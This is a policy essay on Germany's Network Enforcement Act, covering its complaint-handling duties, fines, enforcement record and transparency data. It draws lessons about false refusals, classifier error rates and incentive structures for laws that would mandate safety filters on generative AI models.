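# What Germany's rules on automated moderation teach about mandatory AI safety filters

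## What the Network Enforcement Act required

The Network Enforcement Act (Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, or NetzDG) was a 2017 German law that governed how large social networks handled complaints about criminal posts. It set deadlines for removing such posts and allowed fines of up to €50 million for networks that systematically failed to comply. EU law replaced most of it in 2024.

People who have studied the law disagree about whether it did good or harm. In *Germany* (2017), the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 called for its repeal, partly because the Act did nothing about over-blocking, the removal of lawful posts because of legal pressure. The Counter Extremism Project (2019) described the law as a key test for fighting hate speech online and reported that supporters think it necessary. Daniel Holznagel, a judge who helped to draft the law as a ministry official, concludes in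 *The Free Speech Recession Hits Home* that the networks' own statistics have proved the fear of over-blocking unfounded. The think tank Justitia added a footnote to that passage citing its reports on similar laws in authoritarian states.

The dispute matters for generative AI models, which are programs that write text or make images on request. Legislators who want to force these models to refuse certain requests can cite the NetzDG as proof that mandated moderation works, and opponents can cite it as proof that mandates lead to censorship, even though the law never required an automatic filter.

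### Why Germany passed it

In September 2015, when refugee arrivals were near their peak and xenophobic abuse was spreading online, Justice Minister Heiko Maas and Facebook agreed to form a task force of internet companies, including Google and Twitter, and civil-society groups. By December the companies had promised to set up simple reporting tools and to check and delete most unlawful posts within 24 hours, according to law professor Alexander Peukert's *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz* (2022). These promises contained the core of the later law, but companies could not be punished for breaking them.

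The youth-protection agency jugendschutz.net then tested whether the companies kept their word. In January and February 2017 its staff reported 540 posts that they judged criminal, at first from an ordinary user account. YouTube removed 90% of the posts reported to it, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017), from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, put these figures at the front of its case for legislation. The Bundesregierung (2020), Germany's federal government, noted in its later evaluation of the law that nearly all the remaining posts came down when the agency reported them again under its own name. So the companies could recognise the posts as criminal, but they lacked a reliable way of dealing with complaints from ordinary users, which the law then addressed.

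In an earlier round of the test, in the summer of 2016, YouTube removed only 10% of the posts that the agency reported as an ordinary user, Facebook 46% and Twitter 1%. YouTube therefore improved greatly before there was any statute, while Facebook's removal rate fell. This could suggest that voluntary promises worked, but lawmakers had begun work on new obligations by the end of 2016, and the prospect of a law may also have influenced YouTube. The test included only posts that the testers thought criminal, so it measured how many of those the networks failed to remove, but not how many lawful posts they wrongly took down.

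Critics countered that companies across the EU were removing 70% of reported hate speech within 24 hours under a voluntary code of conduct. Kettemann (2019) cites this argument in *Follow-up to the Comparative Study on Blocking, Filtering and Take-down*, a report for the Council of Europe. The government also wanted to address false news, which had become a priority after the American election campaign of 2016, but the law covered a false story only if publishing it was already a crime.

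### Who had to do what

The Bundestag's *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017) applied to commercial platforms on which users share content of any kind with one another or with the public. A network had to follow the rules on complaints and reports once it had two million registered users in Germany. The law did not cover news sites, private messaging or platforms for one kind of content, such as professional networks, online games and marketplaces. The ministry expected that no more than ten networks would have to report. By the end of 2019, the networks that had published reports, some of them voluntarily, included Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Reddit, TikTok, SoundCloud and the petition site Change.org.

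The law created no new speech crimes. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) points out that it listed 22 offences already in the Criminal Code, and that "hate speech" is not a technical term of German law. The list included incitement to hatred, insult, defamation, threats, the use of symbols of unconstitutional organisations and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. Peukert could find no clear principle behind the selection. For example, Parliament removed the offence of disparaging the federal president but kept the forgery of data intended as evidence.

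The original law also did not regulate a company's own terms of service or community standards. If a post breaks those rules, the company may remove it under its contract with the user, even if the post is not criminal. The NetzDG set a minimum for handling certain criminal content and left open how much further a company could go.

The network had to offer users a reporting tool that was easy to find and always available. When it received a complaint, it had to take note of it at once and check whether the reported post was unlawful. If the post was "manifestly unlawful", the network had 24 hours to remove it or block access to it. It normally had seven days for other unlawful posts. The network then had to tell the complainant and the author what it had decided and why, and keep any removed post for ten weeks as evidence.

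The 24-hour deadline covers only "manifestly" unlawful posts. The Bundestag's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktionen der CDU/CSU und SPD* (2017), the amendments with which parliament's legal affairs committee reworked the bill, says a post is manifestly unlawful only if trained staff can usually see at once that it is, and in any case within 24 hours with reasonable effort. If doubt remains after that, the 24-hour deadline does not apply. Heldt was not satisfied with the official explanations, which depend on whether a case needs "in-depth examination" but do not settle where such an examination begins. The campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft (2017) had worried that, under the drafts, staff without legal training would delete posts when in doubt, because they would face huge numbers of complaints and a vague standard.

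In response to that danger, the committee changed the longer deadline from a strict seven days to "as a rule within seven days". A network could take longer if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was false or on other facts, and it could ask the author for comment first. It could also refer a hard case to an independent self-regulation body approved by the Federal Office of Justice and accept that body's decision. The committee believed these changes removed the incentive to delete posts for lack of time. That seems too confident, because a network could still choose to delete posts quickly rather than use the extra time.

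Networks that received more than 100 complaints about unlawful content in a year had to publish a report in German every six months. Each report had to state how many complaints the network received, from whom and on what grounds, how many led to removal and how quickly, and who handled the complaints.

The statute set the ordinary maximum fine at €5 million. A reference to Germany's general law on regulatory offences raised this tenfold for companies, to the well-known €50 million, though the authorities fined Facebook far less. The law regulated a procedure and did not penalise isolated mistakes within it. According to the committee, the offence was systemic failure, which only persistent breaches could show. Peukert contrasts this with the French "Loi Avia", which attached fines directly to the failure to delete an individual post and which France's Constitutional Council struck down in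 June 2020.

### From 2017 to 2024

Parliament fast-tracked the NetzDG and passed it on 30 June 2017, against the advice of most experts, according to Kettemann. It came into force on 1 October. Networks had three months to set up their complaint procedures, so the main duties took full effect on 1 January 2018. The government sent parliament its evaluation in September 2020.

An amending act of 3 June 2021 substantially revised the law (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026). People could now appeal to a network that had removed their posts or rejected their complaints. A parallel law against right-wing extremism and hate crime made further changes. New duties in this period included reporting suspected serious crimes to law enforcement, with data identifying the user. Google and Meta, and later TikTok and Twitter, challenged that duty in court and largely won, Holznagel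 reports, because EU law leaves the regulation of an online service mainly to the country where it is based. In Peukert's view, the revision turned a statute about enforcing criminal law into one about regulating platforms, with procedures to protect lawful speech as well as to remove unlawful speech.

In October 2022 the EU adopted its own regulation on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covered most of the same matters as the NetzDG. The German government announced in 2023 that it would repeal the NetzDG. On 6 May 2024 Germany enacted a statute to implement the DSA, the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz, whose name also translates as "Digital Services Act". The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published its text as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2022/2065* (2024).

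### No duty to search

The NetzDG did not require networks to search for criminal posts. The German government wrote in its 2020 evaluation of the law that providers only had to check specific posts that someone had reported, and that it was therefore crucial for users to be able to report posts easily.

EU law limited what the NetzDG could require. Under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a company that stores other people's content must act quickly once it knows that some of it is illegal. The NetzDG built on this rule, but it had to comply with Article 15 of the directive, which forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor everything that users store.

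The ministry's draft of the Act of 14 March 2017 would have required networks to take effective measures against the renewed upload of posts they had already removed. Digitale Gesellschaft objected that this was technically possible only with upload filters, which compare every new post with the deleted ones, and that it amounted to the general monitoring that EU law prohibits. The draft of 27 March dropped this clause but still required networks to remove all copies of an unlawful post already on the platform. The Bundestag's committee struck out that duty in June. It argued that a copy is hard to define, because someone may repeat the same words as a quotation or in a news report, and that networks would have to make difficult assessments to check the context of each copy.

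Kettemann nevertheless holds that the law encouraged monitoring and filtering, since companies had to delete certain posts within very short periods. This is plausible, because a company with 24 hours to answer a complaint has some reason to find the post before anyone complains. But the NetzDG required neither monitoring nor filtering, so a network that dealt properly with every complaint using only human reviewers, and met its other obligations, complied in full.

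Discussions of the NetzDG often confuse three practices, of which the law required only the first. In complaint-based removal, a person reports a post and the company decides what to do with it. In proactive detection, the company finds posts automatically before any user complains, often by its own choice and under its own platform rules. In compulsory filtering, a law requires the company to check content automatically and block what is prohibited. Some other German and EU rules come closer to compulsory filtering.

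A law that requires a generative model to refuse requests or block outputs is much more like compulsory filtering than like the NetzDG. The model must handle each request as it arrives, without a complainant having first picked out the suspicious ones, and this also affects how many errors to expect.

### How to count a filter's mistakes

Automatic detection usually relies on a classifier, a program that scores how likely a text or image is to belong to a category such as hate speech. The company chooses a threshold score above which the system acts, for example by removing the post or sending it to a human reviewer. A false positive is an acceptable post that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a prohibited post that it misses.

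Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 posts, of which 100 are prohibited. The base rate, the share of checked posts that are prohibited, is 1%. The classifier flags 80 of the prohibited posts and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 lawful ones. Its recall, the share of prohibited posts that it flags, is 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that are prohibited, is 80 out of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the posts it flags are lawful, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of lawful posts.

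With a higher threshold, the classifier might flag only 50 of the prohibited posts and 10 lawful ones. Precision would rise to 83%, but recall would fall to 50%, so half of the prohibited posts would stay up. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the scores separate the two groups of posts perfectly.

The base rate matters just as much. The table keeps the original threshold and error rates and changes only the mix of posts the classifier checks.

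| 10,000 posts to check | Prohibited posts | Prohibited posts flagged | Lawful posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts on a network | 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| All posts, with prohibited ones rarer | 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Only posts that users have reported | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 95% |

The same program looks excellent on complaints and poor on everything that people post, because complainants have already done much of the sorting. Results on real complaints would be worse than the last row suggests, since users tend to report posts that are at least offensive, and a classifier will probably misjudge those more often than harmless posts such as holiday photographs. Still, a good result on reported posts is no evidence that the tool would work well as a filter on all posts.

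A refusal is a generative model's response declining to answer a request. Developers train the model to respond this way, so a separate program need not score the request.

An output filter is a separate system that checks the model's output and can block it before the user sees it. It is often a classifier with its own threshold. If it blocks an answer that the user should have received, that counts as a false refusal, just as it does when the model itself wrongly declines.

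## What platforms risked and what they were fined for

The NetzDG raised fears of over-blocking because a network that kept failing to delete criminal posts risked a heavy fine, while the Act named no separate penalty for deleting lawful ones. Heldt notes that the short deadlines strengthened the incentive to delete posts without looking closely.

### When deletion is the cheaper mistake

Suppose a moderator thinks a post is unlawful with probability p. Leaving it up is a mistake only if the post really is unlawful. If that mistake costs the company U, leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × U. Deleting it is a mistake only if the post is lawful, which has probability 1 − p. If that mistake costs O, deletion has an expected cost of (1 − p) × O. Deletion is therefore cheaper when

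p × U > (1 − p) × O, or, rearranged, p > O / (O + U).

If deleting a lawful post (O) and leaving up an unlawful one (U) are equally bad for the company, say O = 1 and U = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and the company deletes only posts it thinks are more likely unlawful than lawful. If legal pressure raises U to 9 and O stays at 1, the threshold falls to 0.1, and the company deletes even posts it believes are almost 90% likely to be lawful.

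Suppose a company reviews 100 posts that each have a 20% chance of being unlawful. Leaving them all up means about 20 mistakes, and deleting them all means about 80. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the company leaves the posts up. If leaving up an unlawful post costs nine times as much as deleting a lawful one (U = 9), leaving them all up costs about 180 and deleting them all costs about 80. The company then deletes all 100, including about 80 lawful ones, even though its moderators judge posts as well as before. When a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the same formula gives the score above which automatic deletion costs less than leaving a post up.

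The company can also pay for a closer review, for example by a lawyer who can determine with certainty whether a post is unlawful. Suppose a post has a 20% chance of being unlawful. Without the lawyer, the cheaper choice between deleting it and leaving it up has an expected cost of 0.2 when U = 1 and 0.8 when U = 9, so the higher penalty makes it worth spending up to four times as much on the lawyer. Fines can therefore lead to more careful decisions as well as more deletions, provided the company has time for the review.

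The law punished systemic failure and not single mistakes, so €50 million is the wrong value for U in the formula. A missed post adds to U only by making a finding of systemic failure more likely. If it raised the chance of a €2 million fine by one in a million, it would add €2 to U.

Two other rules weakened the threat of fines. The office had to ask a court whether a post was unlawful before fining a network for leaving it up. If a network accepted an approved self-regulation body's ruling on a hard case, the office could not later fine the network on the grounds that the ruling was wrong. But the office approved the first such body only in January 2020, and by June that body had published three decisions, two of which found the post lawful.

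None of this eliminates the incentive. A network applies one policy to thousands of complaints, and a compliance department worried about its overall record can lower the threshold for all of them. Fines are also only part of U. The law professor Martin Eifert, who wrote an expert report for the government's evaluation, observed that a criminal post left online stays visible and may cause a scandal, while the public hears of a wrongful deletion only if the author complains publicly.

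Eifert nevertheless thought the Act did not push companies only towards deletion, because a network that systematically deleted too much would also be failing to provide a proper procedure. Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, object that he relied on a provision that penalises faults in the channels for submitting complaints, when a different one covers how networks handle complaints. Eifert conceded that the justice ministry's guidelines on fines dealt mainly with deleting too little, so a company reading them would have seen the danger there.

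Suppose a law can fine a company for each prohibited answer its generative model gives. Each time the model answers a doubtful request, U then includes the full penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Refusing may do the company no more harm than annoying a user. A law that penalises only systemic failure, as the NetzDG did, leaves more room to answer doubtful requests.

### Many proceedings, hardly any fines

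Lawmakers had expected the office to open about 500 proceedings a year over how platforms handled complaints. They assumed that users in Germany made at least 500,000 complaints a year, that about 25,000 dissatisfied complainants would turn to the office, and that most of these reports would be unfounded. The office estimated that it would need 39.5 posts, and the expected cost was about €4 million a year.

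Liesching and colleagues read this as a forecast of 500 justified proceedings a year and contrast it with the fact that the office issued no fines for complaint handling between January 2018 and the end of May 2020. But the bill forecast proceedings, not fines, and the number of proceedings was close to the forecast. The Bundesregierung reports that the office had opened 1,462 by 30 June 2020, or about 540 a year, and that 1,353 of these began with a user's report that a network had not deleted a post. By then the office had dropped 682 proceedings and imposed one fine, and the rest were still open.

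The office explained that most of the reports it received concerned posts whose legality was not obvious either way, and hardly any concerned "manifestly" unlawful ones. Even when the office thought a network had misjudged such a post, it had to show that a systemic failure had caused the mistake. It described these cases as legally complex and demanding on staff.

Liesching and colleagues conclude that the Act had little practical importance. The lack of fines does not establish this on its own, since companies that comply to avoid fines are not fined either. Some evidence suggests that the companies took the threat seriously. Heldt counted about 65 people working on NetzDG complaints for Facebook in 2018, about 100 for YouTube and more than 50 for Twitter. The Federal Statistical Office put the cost of compliance for business at €20.4 million. The government had estimated €29 million, and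 the industry association Bitkom had predicted €530 million.

The office also had no power to order a network to fix a badly designed complaint form, though it could fine the network for it. The government raised this gap in the amending bill it sent to the Bundestag in 2020. Both the office and the companies told Eifert that they found it harder to talk to each other because the office could only impose fines.

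### Facebook's missing complaints

The only fine in this period came in early July 2019, when the Federal Office for Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its transparency report for the first half of 2018 (Drabiniok, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, 2019). The office objected mainly that Facebook had left out many of the complaints it received. Facebook considered the law unclear and said it might appeal, according to DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019).

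The dispute was over what counts as a NetzDG complaint. YouTube and Twitter included the NetzDG option in the ordinary button for reporting a post. Facebook's button offered only categories from its own platform rules, and users had to find the NetzDG form through a link beside the company's legal notice, far from the post they wanted to report. Users who found the form were warned that false statements could be punishable. Facebook was the largest network, but it counted only complaints made on this form, so it reported 886 for a half-year in which Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000.

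The office rejected this way of counting. In its view, a complaint about a criminal post normally counted as a NetzDG complaint, whichever button the user had pressed. The only exception was when users could easily see that the ordinary button would not lead to a NetzDG check and could easily find the route that would. Facebook's design did not make this clear.

Eifert identified the incentive behind such designs. The more the NetzDG requires for each complaint, the more a company gains by steering complaints into its less regulated system for enforcing its own rules. The threshold formula omits this response, in which the company reduces the number of decisions the law covers instead of deleting more or judging better. A law on generative models that imposes duties only on requests labelled in a certain way would invite the same response.

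Heldt judged the half-yearly reports unfit as a basis for reforming the law mainly because of the hidden form. Different counting methods also made the reports hard to compare. Some companies counted each complaint once, even when it covered several posts, while others counted each post. For the second half of 2018, Eifert's report put Facebook's removal rate at 73.8%. Liesching and colleagues divided the number of deleted posts by the number of reported posts, rather than complaints, and arrived at 35.2%. Both figures come from the same half-yearly report, but a reader could take the first as a sign of hasty deletion and the second as a sign of restraint.

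Most networks also checked a post against their own platform rules first and turned to criminal law only if it passed. Of the networks that reported, only YouTube stated how many deletions came from the first check. The other reports did not show how often networks deleted a post because of German criminal law rather than their own rules.

The Bundesregierung was more positive than Heldt. It noted that the public had previously known almost nothing about complaint numbers and deletions, and that nearly all companies had improved their reports over time. Yet it accepted that the data could not show how good the companies' decisions were. The office could check only that the reports addressed whether networks informed complainants and authors, not whether the networks had done so as they claimed.

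### What the official monitor could test

The Act allowed the office to appoint an outside monitor to continue the kind of test jugendschutz.net had run before 2018. Intelligent Data Analytics, the only applicant, began work in January 2019 under a two-year contract worth about €1.4 million. Its staff searched four networks by hand for posts they considered clearly unlawful, reported them and recorded what happened. The office at first refused to release the results, but Liesching and colleagues obtained them in 2021 with a freedom-of-information request.

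| Share of reported posts removed | First half of 2019 | Second half of 2019 | First half of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 45% | 59% | 56% |
| Instagram | 13% | 55% | 50% |
| Twitter | 6% | 20% | 33% |
| YouTube | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| All reported posts | 19% | 45% | 50% |

The monitor changed its test between rounds, which may explain some of the networks' large apparent improvement within 18 months. The first round covered four offences, including insult and depictions of violence. The second added others, such as incitement to hatred and the use of banned symbols, which may be easier to recognise. The monitor reported only 29 posts to YouTube in the first round and 374 in the second. In the first round, it sent nearly all its Twitter complaints through the ordinary reporting button but most of its Facebook complaints through the NetzDG form. The monitor did not explain in its reports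 how staff decided that a post was clearly criminal, so a network that refused to delete one may sometimes have been right.

Liesching and colleagues average the results for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube over all three rounds and get 37.3%, compared with 43.3% in the jugendschutz.net test of early 2017. They infer that the Act brought no measurable increase. That conclusion depends heavily on the weak first round. The averages for the individual rounds are about 23%, 39% and 50%, and the last is above the 2017 figure. Because the tests differed in offences, posts and testers, neither comparison can show what the law achieved.

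The government paid the monitor to report posts it thought unlawful and check whether networks removed them. This could reveal only false negatives, because the monitor did not also report lawful posts to see whether networks would delete them. The government had no comparable test of over-blocking.

### The country-of-origin problem

Even a well-run office would have faced a legal obstacle, because the largest networks ran their European business from Ireland, and the E-Commerce Directive makes Ireland mainly responsible for regulating them. Another member state may restrict a service only on narrow grounds, such as fighting crime. The measure must be proportionate and must target "a given" service that harms or seriously endangers one of the interests those grounds protect.

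The NetzDG applied to every large social network that served Germany. Lawmakers argued that it fell within the directive's exception because it covered a specific type of service. Liesching (2020), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes*, told parliament that this was a semantic trick, since the directive permits measures only against a particular provider, not a whole category. Most legal scholars who wrote on the question agreed with him. He thought it almost certain that the EU's Court of Justice would find a breach as soon as it examined the Act.

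As a partial concession, the government's 2020 bill exempted video-sharing services based elsewhere in the EU from the general duties for videos involving certain offences. The office would instead have to issue an order in each case. Liesching pointed out that, oddly, YouTube would be free of the general duties for videos that incited hatred or showed child sexual abuse, but not for videos that were merely insulting. YouTube told his research team that Irish law applied to it and that it was following the NetzDG voluntarily.

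A service outside the EU could not rely on the directive, but it was harder for the office to reach. By 2020 the office had opened six pilot cases against American providers that had not named anyone in Germany to receive legal documents, and it depended on international legal assistance to pursue them. The best-known case against a service outside the EU was Telegram, a messaging service run from Dubai. Despite the exemption for private messaging, the office treated Telegram as a social network because of its public channels and large groups. In October 2022 it announced two fines totaling €5.125 million. It fined Telegram €4.25 million for lacking a proper way to report unlawful posts and €875,000 for not naming a legal agent in Germany. Neither fine was final yet.

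Germany fined Facebook for an incomplete report and Telegram for lacking a reporting channel and a legal agent. Neither fine was for misjudging a particular post.

The office came closer to enforcing the law's central requirement in April 2023, when it announced proceedings against Twitter for systemic failure in handling complaints. It said it had evidence that Twitter had left up numerous posts after users reported them. The office considered the posts, which had appeared over about four months, unlawful insults against the same person. The next step would have been to ask a court whether they were unlawful. No fine is known to have followed.

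In November 2023 the Court of Justice decided *Google Ireland*, a case that Google, Meta and TikTok had brought over a similar Austrian law. The court held that a member state may not impose general and abstract duties on a category of online services when the providers are based in another member state. It thereby rejected the reading of the directive on which Germany had relied, much as Liesching had predicted. The NetzDG was not before the court and was not annulled, but the judgment left it with a very weak legal basis against the companies parliament had written it for.

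A member state that imposes general duties on an AI model provider based elsewhere in the EU could face the same objection if the service falls under the directive. An EU regulation avoids this objection because the same duties apply in every member state.

### Enforcement under the Digital Services Act

The DSA is such a regulation. The European Commission itself supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, which for a big company is far more than €50 million. On 5 December 2025 the Commission imposed the first DSA fine, €120 million, on X (formerly Twitter) because its blue tick misled users about which accounts it had verified, its archive of advertisements was inadequate and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. Like the first fine under the NetzDG, this one did not concern the handling of illegal posts.

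The Commission had been investigating how X deals with illegal content since December 2023, and it left that part of the case open when it imposed the fine. In a case that resembles the German dispute of 2019, it provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta's Facebook and Instagram made it needlessly difficult for users to report illegal content. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation into X over the risk that Grok, the generative model built into the platform, would spread illegal content such as manipulated sexual images.

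## How complaints and automatic detection led to removals

While the NetzDG was in force, a large network could remove a post because someone complained about it or because the company's software detected it. The law governed only how networks handled complaints. By 2020, however, Facebook and YouTube were removing far more posts through automatic detection than through complaints, and they did so under their own rules.

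### The path of a reported post

Suppose someone in Germany reports a YouTube comment that calls for attacks on refugees, and ticks a box in the ordinary reporting menu to say that YouTube should block it under the NetzDG. A reviewer first compares the comment with YouTube's platform rules. If it breaks them, YouTube deletes it worldwide and the review ends. If it doesn't, a reviewer checks whether it is a crime under one of the provisions listed in the NetzDG. If it is, YouTube blocks it only in Germany.

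Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit followed the same order, according to the company reports that the German federal government evaluated. At several networks, different teams handled the two steps. Facebook also asked outside lawyers about hard cases 54 times in the first half of 2018, as Echikson and Knodt report in *Germany’s NetzDG* (2018).

A NetzDG complaint started the law's deadlines even if the company deleted the post under its own rules. The company still had to store the deleted post as evidence and count it in its half-yearly report.

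Automatic detection involves fewer steps. When a classifier flags a post, or another program matches it to material the company has already removed, the company deletes it or has a reviewer check it against the platform's rules. Because nobody has complained, the NetzDG's deadlines never begin and the removal does not appear in the NetzDG report.

### Why platform rules decided most cases

When companies removed posts after NetzDG complaints, they usually did so under their own rules. Of the 1,276 posts Facebook took down after such complaints in the second half of 2020, it removed 1,122 (88%) for breaking its community standards and blocked the other 154 under German criminal law. Twitter told Liesching and colleagues that it made 75% of its removals in 2018 and 2019 under its own rules. At YouTube, the share rose from about 72% in the first half of 2018 to 97% in the second half of 2020.

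The order of the checks explains part of this. A network might remove 100 reported posts, of which 60 break both its rules and criminal law, 30 break only its rules and 10 break only the law. If it checks its rules first, it records 90 removals under its rules and 10 under the law, whereas checking the law first would put 30 of the same posts under its rules and 70 under the law. A high share of removals under platform rules is therefore no evidence that most of the removed posts were lawful.

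Facebook's rules also covered more than German criminal law does. Incitement under German law requires, roughly, stirring up hatred against a group, calling for violence or arbitrary measures against it, or attacking its members' human dignity. Facebook's hate speech rules also prohibited harmful stereotypes and calls to exclude people because of a protected characteristic. Facebook banned nudity too, which German law allows.

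YouTube's own rules seem to have expanded to cover more of what German law prohibits. YouTube blocked 7.5% of all reported posts solely because of German law in the first half of 2018, but only 0.6% in the second half of 2020. The total share it removed, under either its own rules or German law, stayed between about 22% and 27%. One likely cause of the decline in blocking is that YouTube banned Holocaust denial worldwide in June 2019. It could then delete such posts everywhere instead of blocking them only in Germany, where Holocaust denial is a crime. The share it blocked solely because of German law fell from 4.1% in the first half of 2019 to 1.4% in the second.

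A company has practical reasons to prefer its own rules, since its moderators can apply one standard in every country without interpreting German criminal law. Liesching and colleagues also see a legal advantage, because leaving up a criminal post could contribute to a fine, while many German courts had allowed platforms to prohibit lawful speech in their terms of service. They conclude that the NetzDG encouraged companies to delete posts under broad rules so that few doubtful ones reached the criminal-law check. Eifert found this plausible but could not confirm it with the material he had.

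The order of the checks fits that account, but it would also suit a company that just wanted the same rules everywhere. The three companies said they had set up the two-step check because of the NetzDG. They already had platform rules, so the law probably mainly added the routine check against German criminal law.

A law that required providers of generative models to report how many requests they refused as illegal could produce equally misleading figures. A provider that applied its own usage policy first would report few such refusals, even if it received many illegal requests.

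### What the complaint figures measured

The table gives the German federal government's figures for three large networks. They count reported posts, so Facebook's 886 complaints from the first half of 2018 appear as 1,704 posts.

| | First half 2018 | Second half 2018 | First half 2019 | Second half 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook:** posts reported | 1,704 | 1,048 | 1,050 | 4,274 |
| Share acted on | 21% | 35% | 33% | 24% |
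| Of these, within 24 hours* | – | 68% | 85% | 87% |
| **YouTube:** posts reported | 214,827 | 250,957 | 304,425 | 277,478 |
| Share acted on | 27% | 22% | 23% | 26% |
| Of these, within 24 hours | 93% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
| **Twitter:** posts reported | 264,818 | 256,462 | 503,464 | 843,527 |
| Share acted on | 11% | 9% | 9% | 16% |
| Of these, within 24 hours | 98% | 99% | 66% | 86% |

*Facebook's 24-hour figures refer to complaints, not individual posts.

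In the first half of 2018, Twitter counted 155 times as many reported posts as Facebook, mainly because Facebook counted only posts reported through its hard-to-find NetzDG form. Each member of Facebook's NetzDG staff therefore received fewer than five reported posts a month.

The forms may also have put people off. Most networks asked complainants to choose the criminal provision that a post had violated. Some of the lawyers and associations that Eifert surveyed thought this too difficult for ordinary users. YouTube avoided the problem by grouping the offences under plainer headings, such as hate speech or violence.

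Twitter may have overcounted complaints. Its reports included all complaints, however users submitted them and whichever category they chose, though Twitter told Liesching and colleagues that it left out those based only on its own rules. Twitter also said that a few accounts sometimes reported very large numbers of posts, and that events such as the 2019 attack in Halle affected the totals. The rise to 843,527 reported posts therefore does not show that criminal posts on Twitter more than tripled in a year.

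The differences in design also make the removal rates hard to compare. A form that only determined users find will probably attract different complaints than a button beside every post would. Facebook later announced that in the first half of 2021 it would add a NetzDG link to each post.

### How quickly networks handled complaints

When a network decided to remove a reported post, it usually did so within a day. In the second half of 2019, the networks that published reports made 88% of removals within 24 hours, 9.4% in 24 to 48 hours, 1.9% in two to seven days, and 0.7% after more than a week.

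It is unclear how many of these quick removals were hard cases, for which the law allowed more time. One network told Eifert that 95% of the posts reported to it were manifestly unlawful, while another put the share at 8.69%. In the second half of 2019, Twitter identified 2,502 cases in which legality depended on disputed facts, but asked the post's author for comment in only 137.

YouTube told Liesching and colleagues that it had preferred to act promptly, even in doubtful cases, to avoid possible heavy fines. This is direct evidence that the threat of fines affected how YouTube worked, although it does not show how many of its decisions would have been different with more time.

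Removal speed depended on more than deadlines. After hackers broke into Twitter's systems in July 2020, the company restricted staff access to internal tools. In that half-year, the share of removals it made within 24 hours fell to about 62%, and nearly 30,000 removals took longer than a week. Twitter attributed almost all of these longer delays to the backlog the restrictions caused.

### Automatic detection on a much larger scale

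In the second half of 2020, Facebook removed 49 million posts worldwide as hate speech. Of the hate speech it removed in the last quarter of that year, it had found 97.1% before any user complained, up from 23.6% in the last quarter of 2017. NetzDG complaints about incitement to hatred led it to remove or block only 397 posts in the same half-year. Liesching and colleagues calculate that this is 0.0008% of the global figure and take it as a sign of how marginal the NetzDG had become.

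That comparison makes the gap look larger than it was. The 49 million removals cover every country and language, and Facebook's definition of hate speech is wider than the German offence. The NetzDG complaint form was also hard to find, which kept the number of complaints low. But even if only 1% of the global removals had concerned posts in Germany, that would have been 490,000 removals, more than 1,200 times the 397.

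YouTube also relied mainly on automatic detection. It deleted 34.7 million videos worldwide in 2020 and found about 94% of them automatically. In the third quarter alone, it removed 1.14 billion comments. These totals include spam, so they are a poor measure of hate speech, but they show that only a small part of YouTube's moderation began with a German complaint.

Of the hate speech Facebook removed, its software found 97.1% before anyone complained. This figure is different from recall, which is the share of all hateful posts on the network that the software finds. Suppose a network has 2,000 hateful posts and the company removes 100, of which its software found 97 and users reported three. The company can truthfully report 97%, but 1,900 hateful posts are still online and the software's recall is below 5%.

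The low recall in this example is realistic. Griffin, in *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate Speech*, cites former Facebook employees who estimated that the company deleted around 5% of hate speech, and leaked internal documents with estimates in the low single figures. The 97.1% figure also doesn't show how many of the removed posts were false positives, and it can rise without any improvement in detection if users report fewer posts.

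### Did the law cause the growth of classifiers?

The NetzDG is a plausible cause of Facebook's shift to proactive removals. These rose from under a quarter of the company's removals to nearly all of them in the three years after the law came into force, and the law's short deadlines gave Facebook a motive to find posts before users reported them.

But Facebook's published figures begin in the last quarter of 2017, when the NetzDG came into force, so they cannot show whether the share was already rising. In December 2017, before the law's main duties took effect, YouTube said that its machine-learning systems had flagged 98% of the videos it removed for violent extremism. Parliament had passed the NetzDG by then, but YouTube had also lost major advertisers that spring because their ads had appeared beside extremist videos.

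A bigger problem for the theory is that the NetzDG applied in one country, while the companies introduced automatic detection around the world. Facebook attributed the growth in its hate speech removals in the first half of 2020 to better detection in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. A German law can hardly explain the work on Burmese, which followed severe criticism of Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. German was not on that list, perhaps because Facebook had extended its detection to German earlier. A better test would compare how much detection grew in German and in languages whose speakers lived under no such law, but Facebook's quarterly figures were global totals.

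The pandemic accounts for some of the growth in 2020. In March, companies sent many human reviewers home and relied more on software. YouTube deleted 11.4 million videos in the second quarter, nearly twice as many as in the first, and said it had accepted more mistakes to keep harmful videos off the site. But Facebook's proactive share for hate speech had already reached about 80% by the third quarter of 2019, so the pandemic can explain only the last part of its rise.

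Advertisers put Facebook under similar pressure in July 2020, when more than a thousand companies joined a boycott over hate speech. Facebook's proactive share was already about 95% by then, so the boycott came too late to explain most of the increase, though it may have encouraged Facebook to keep investing in detection.

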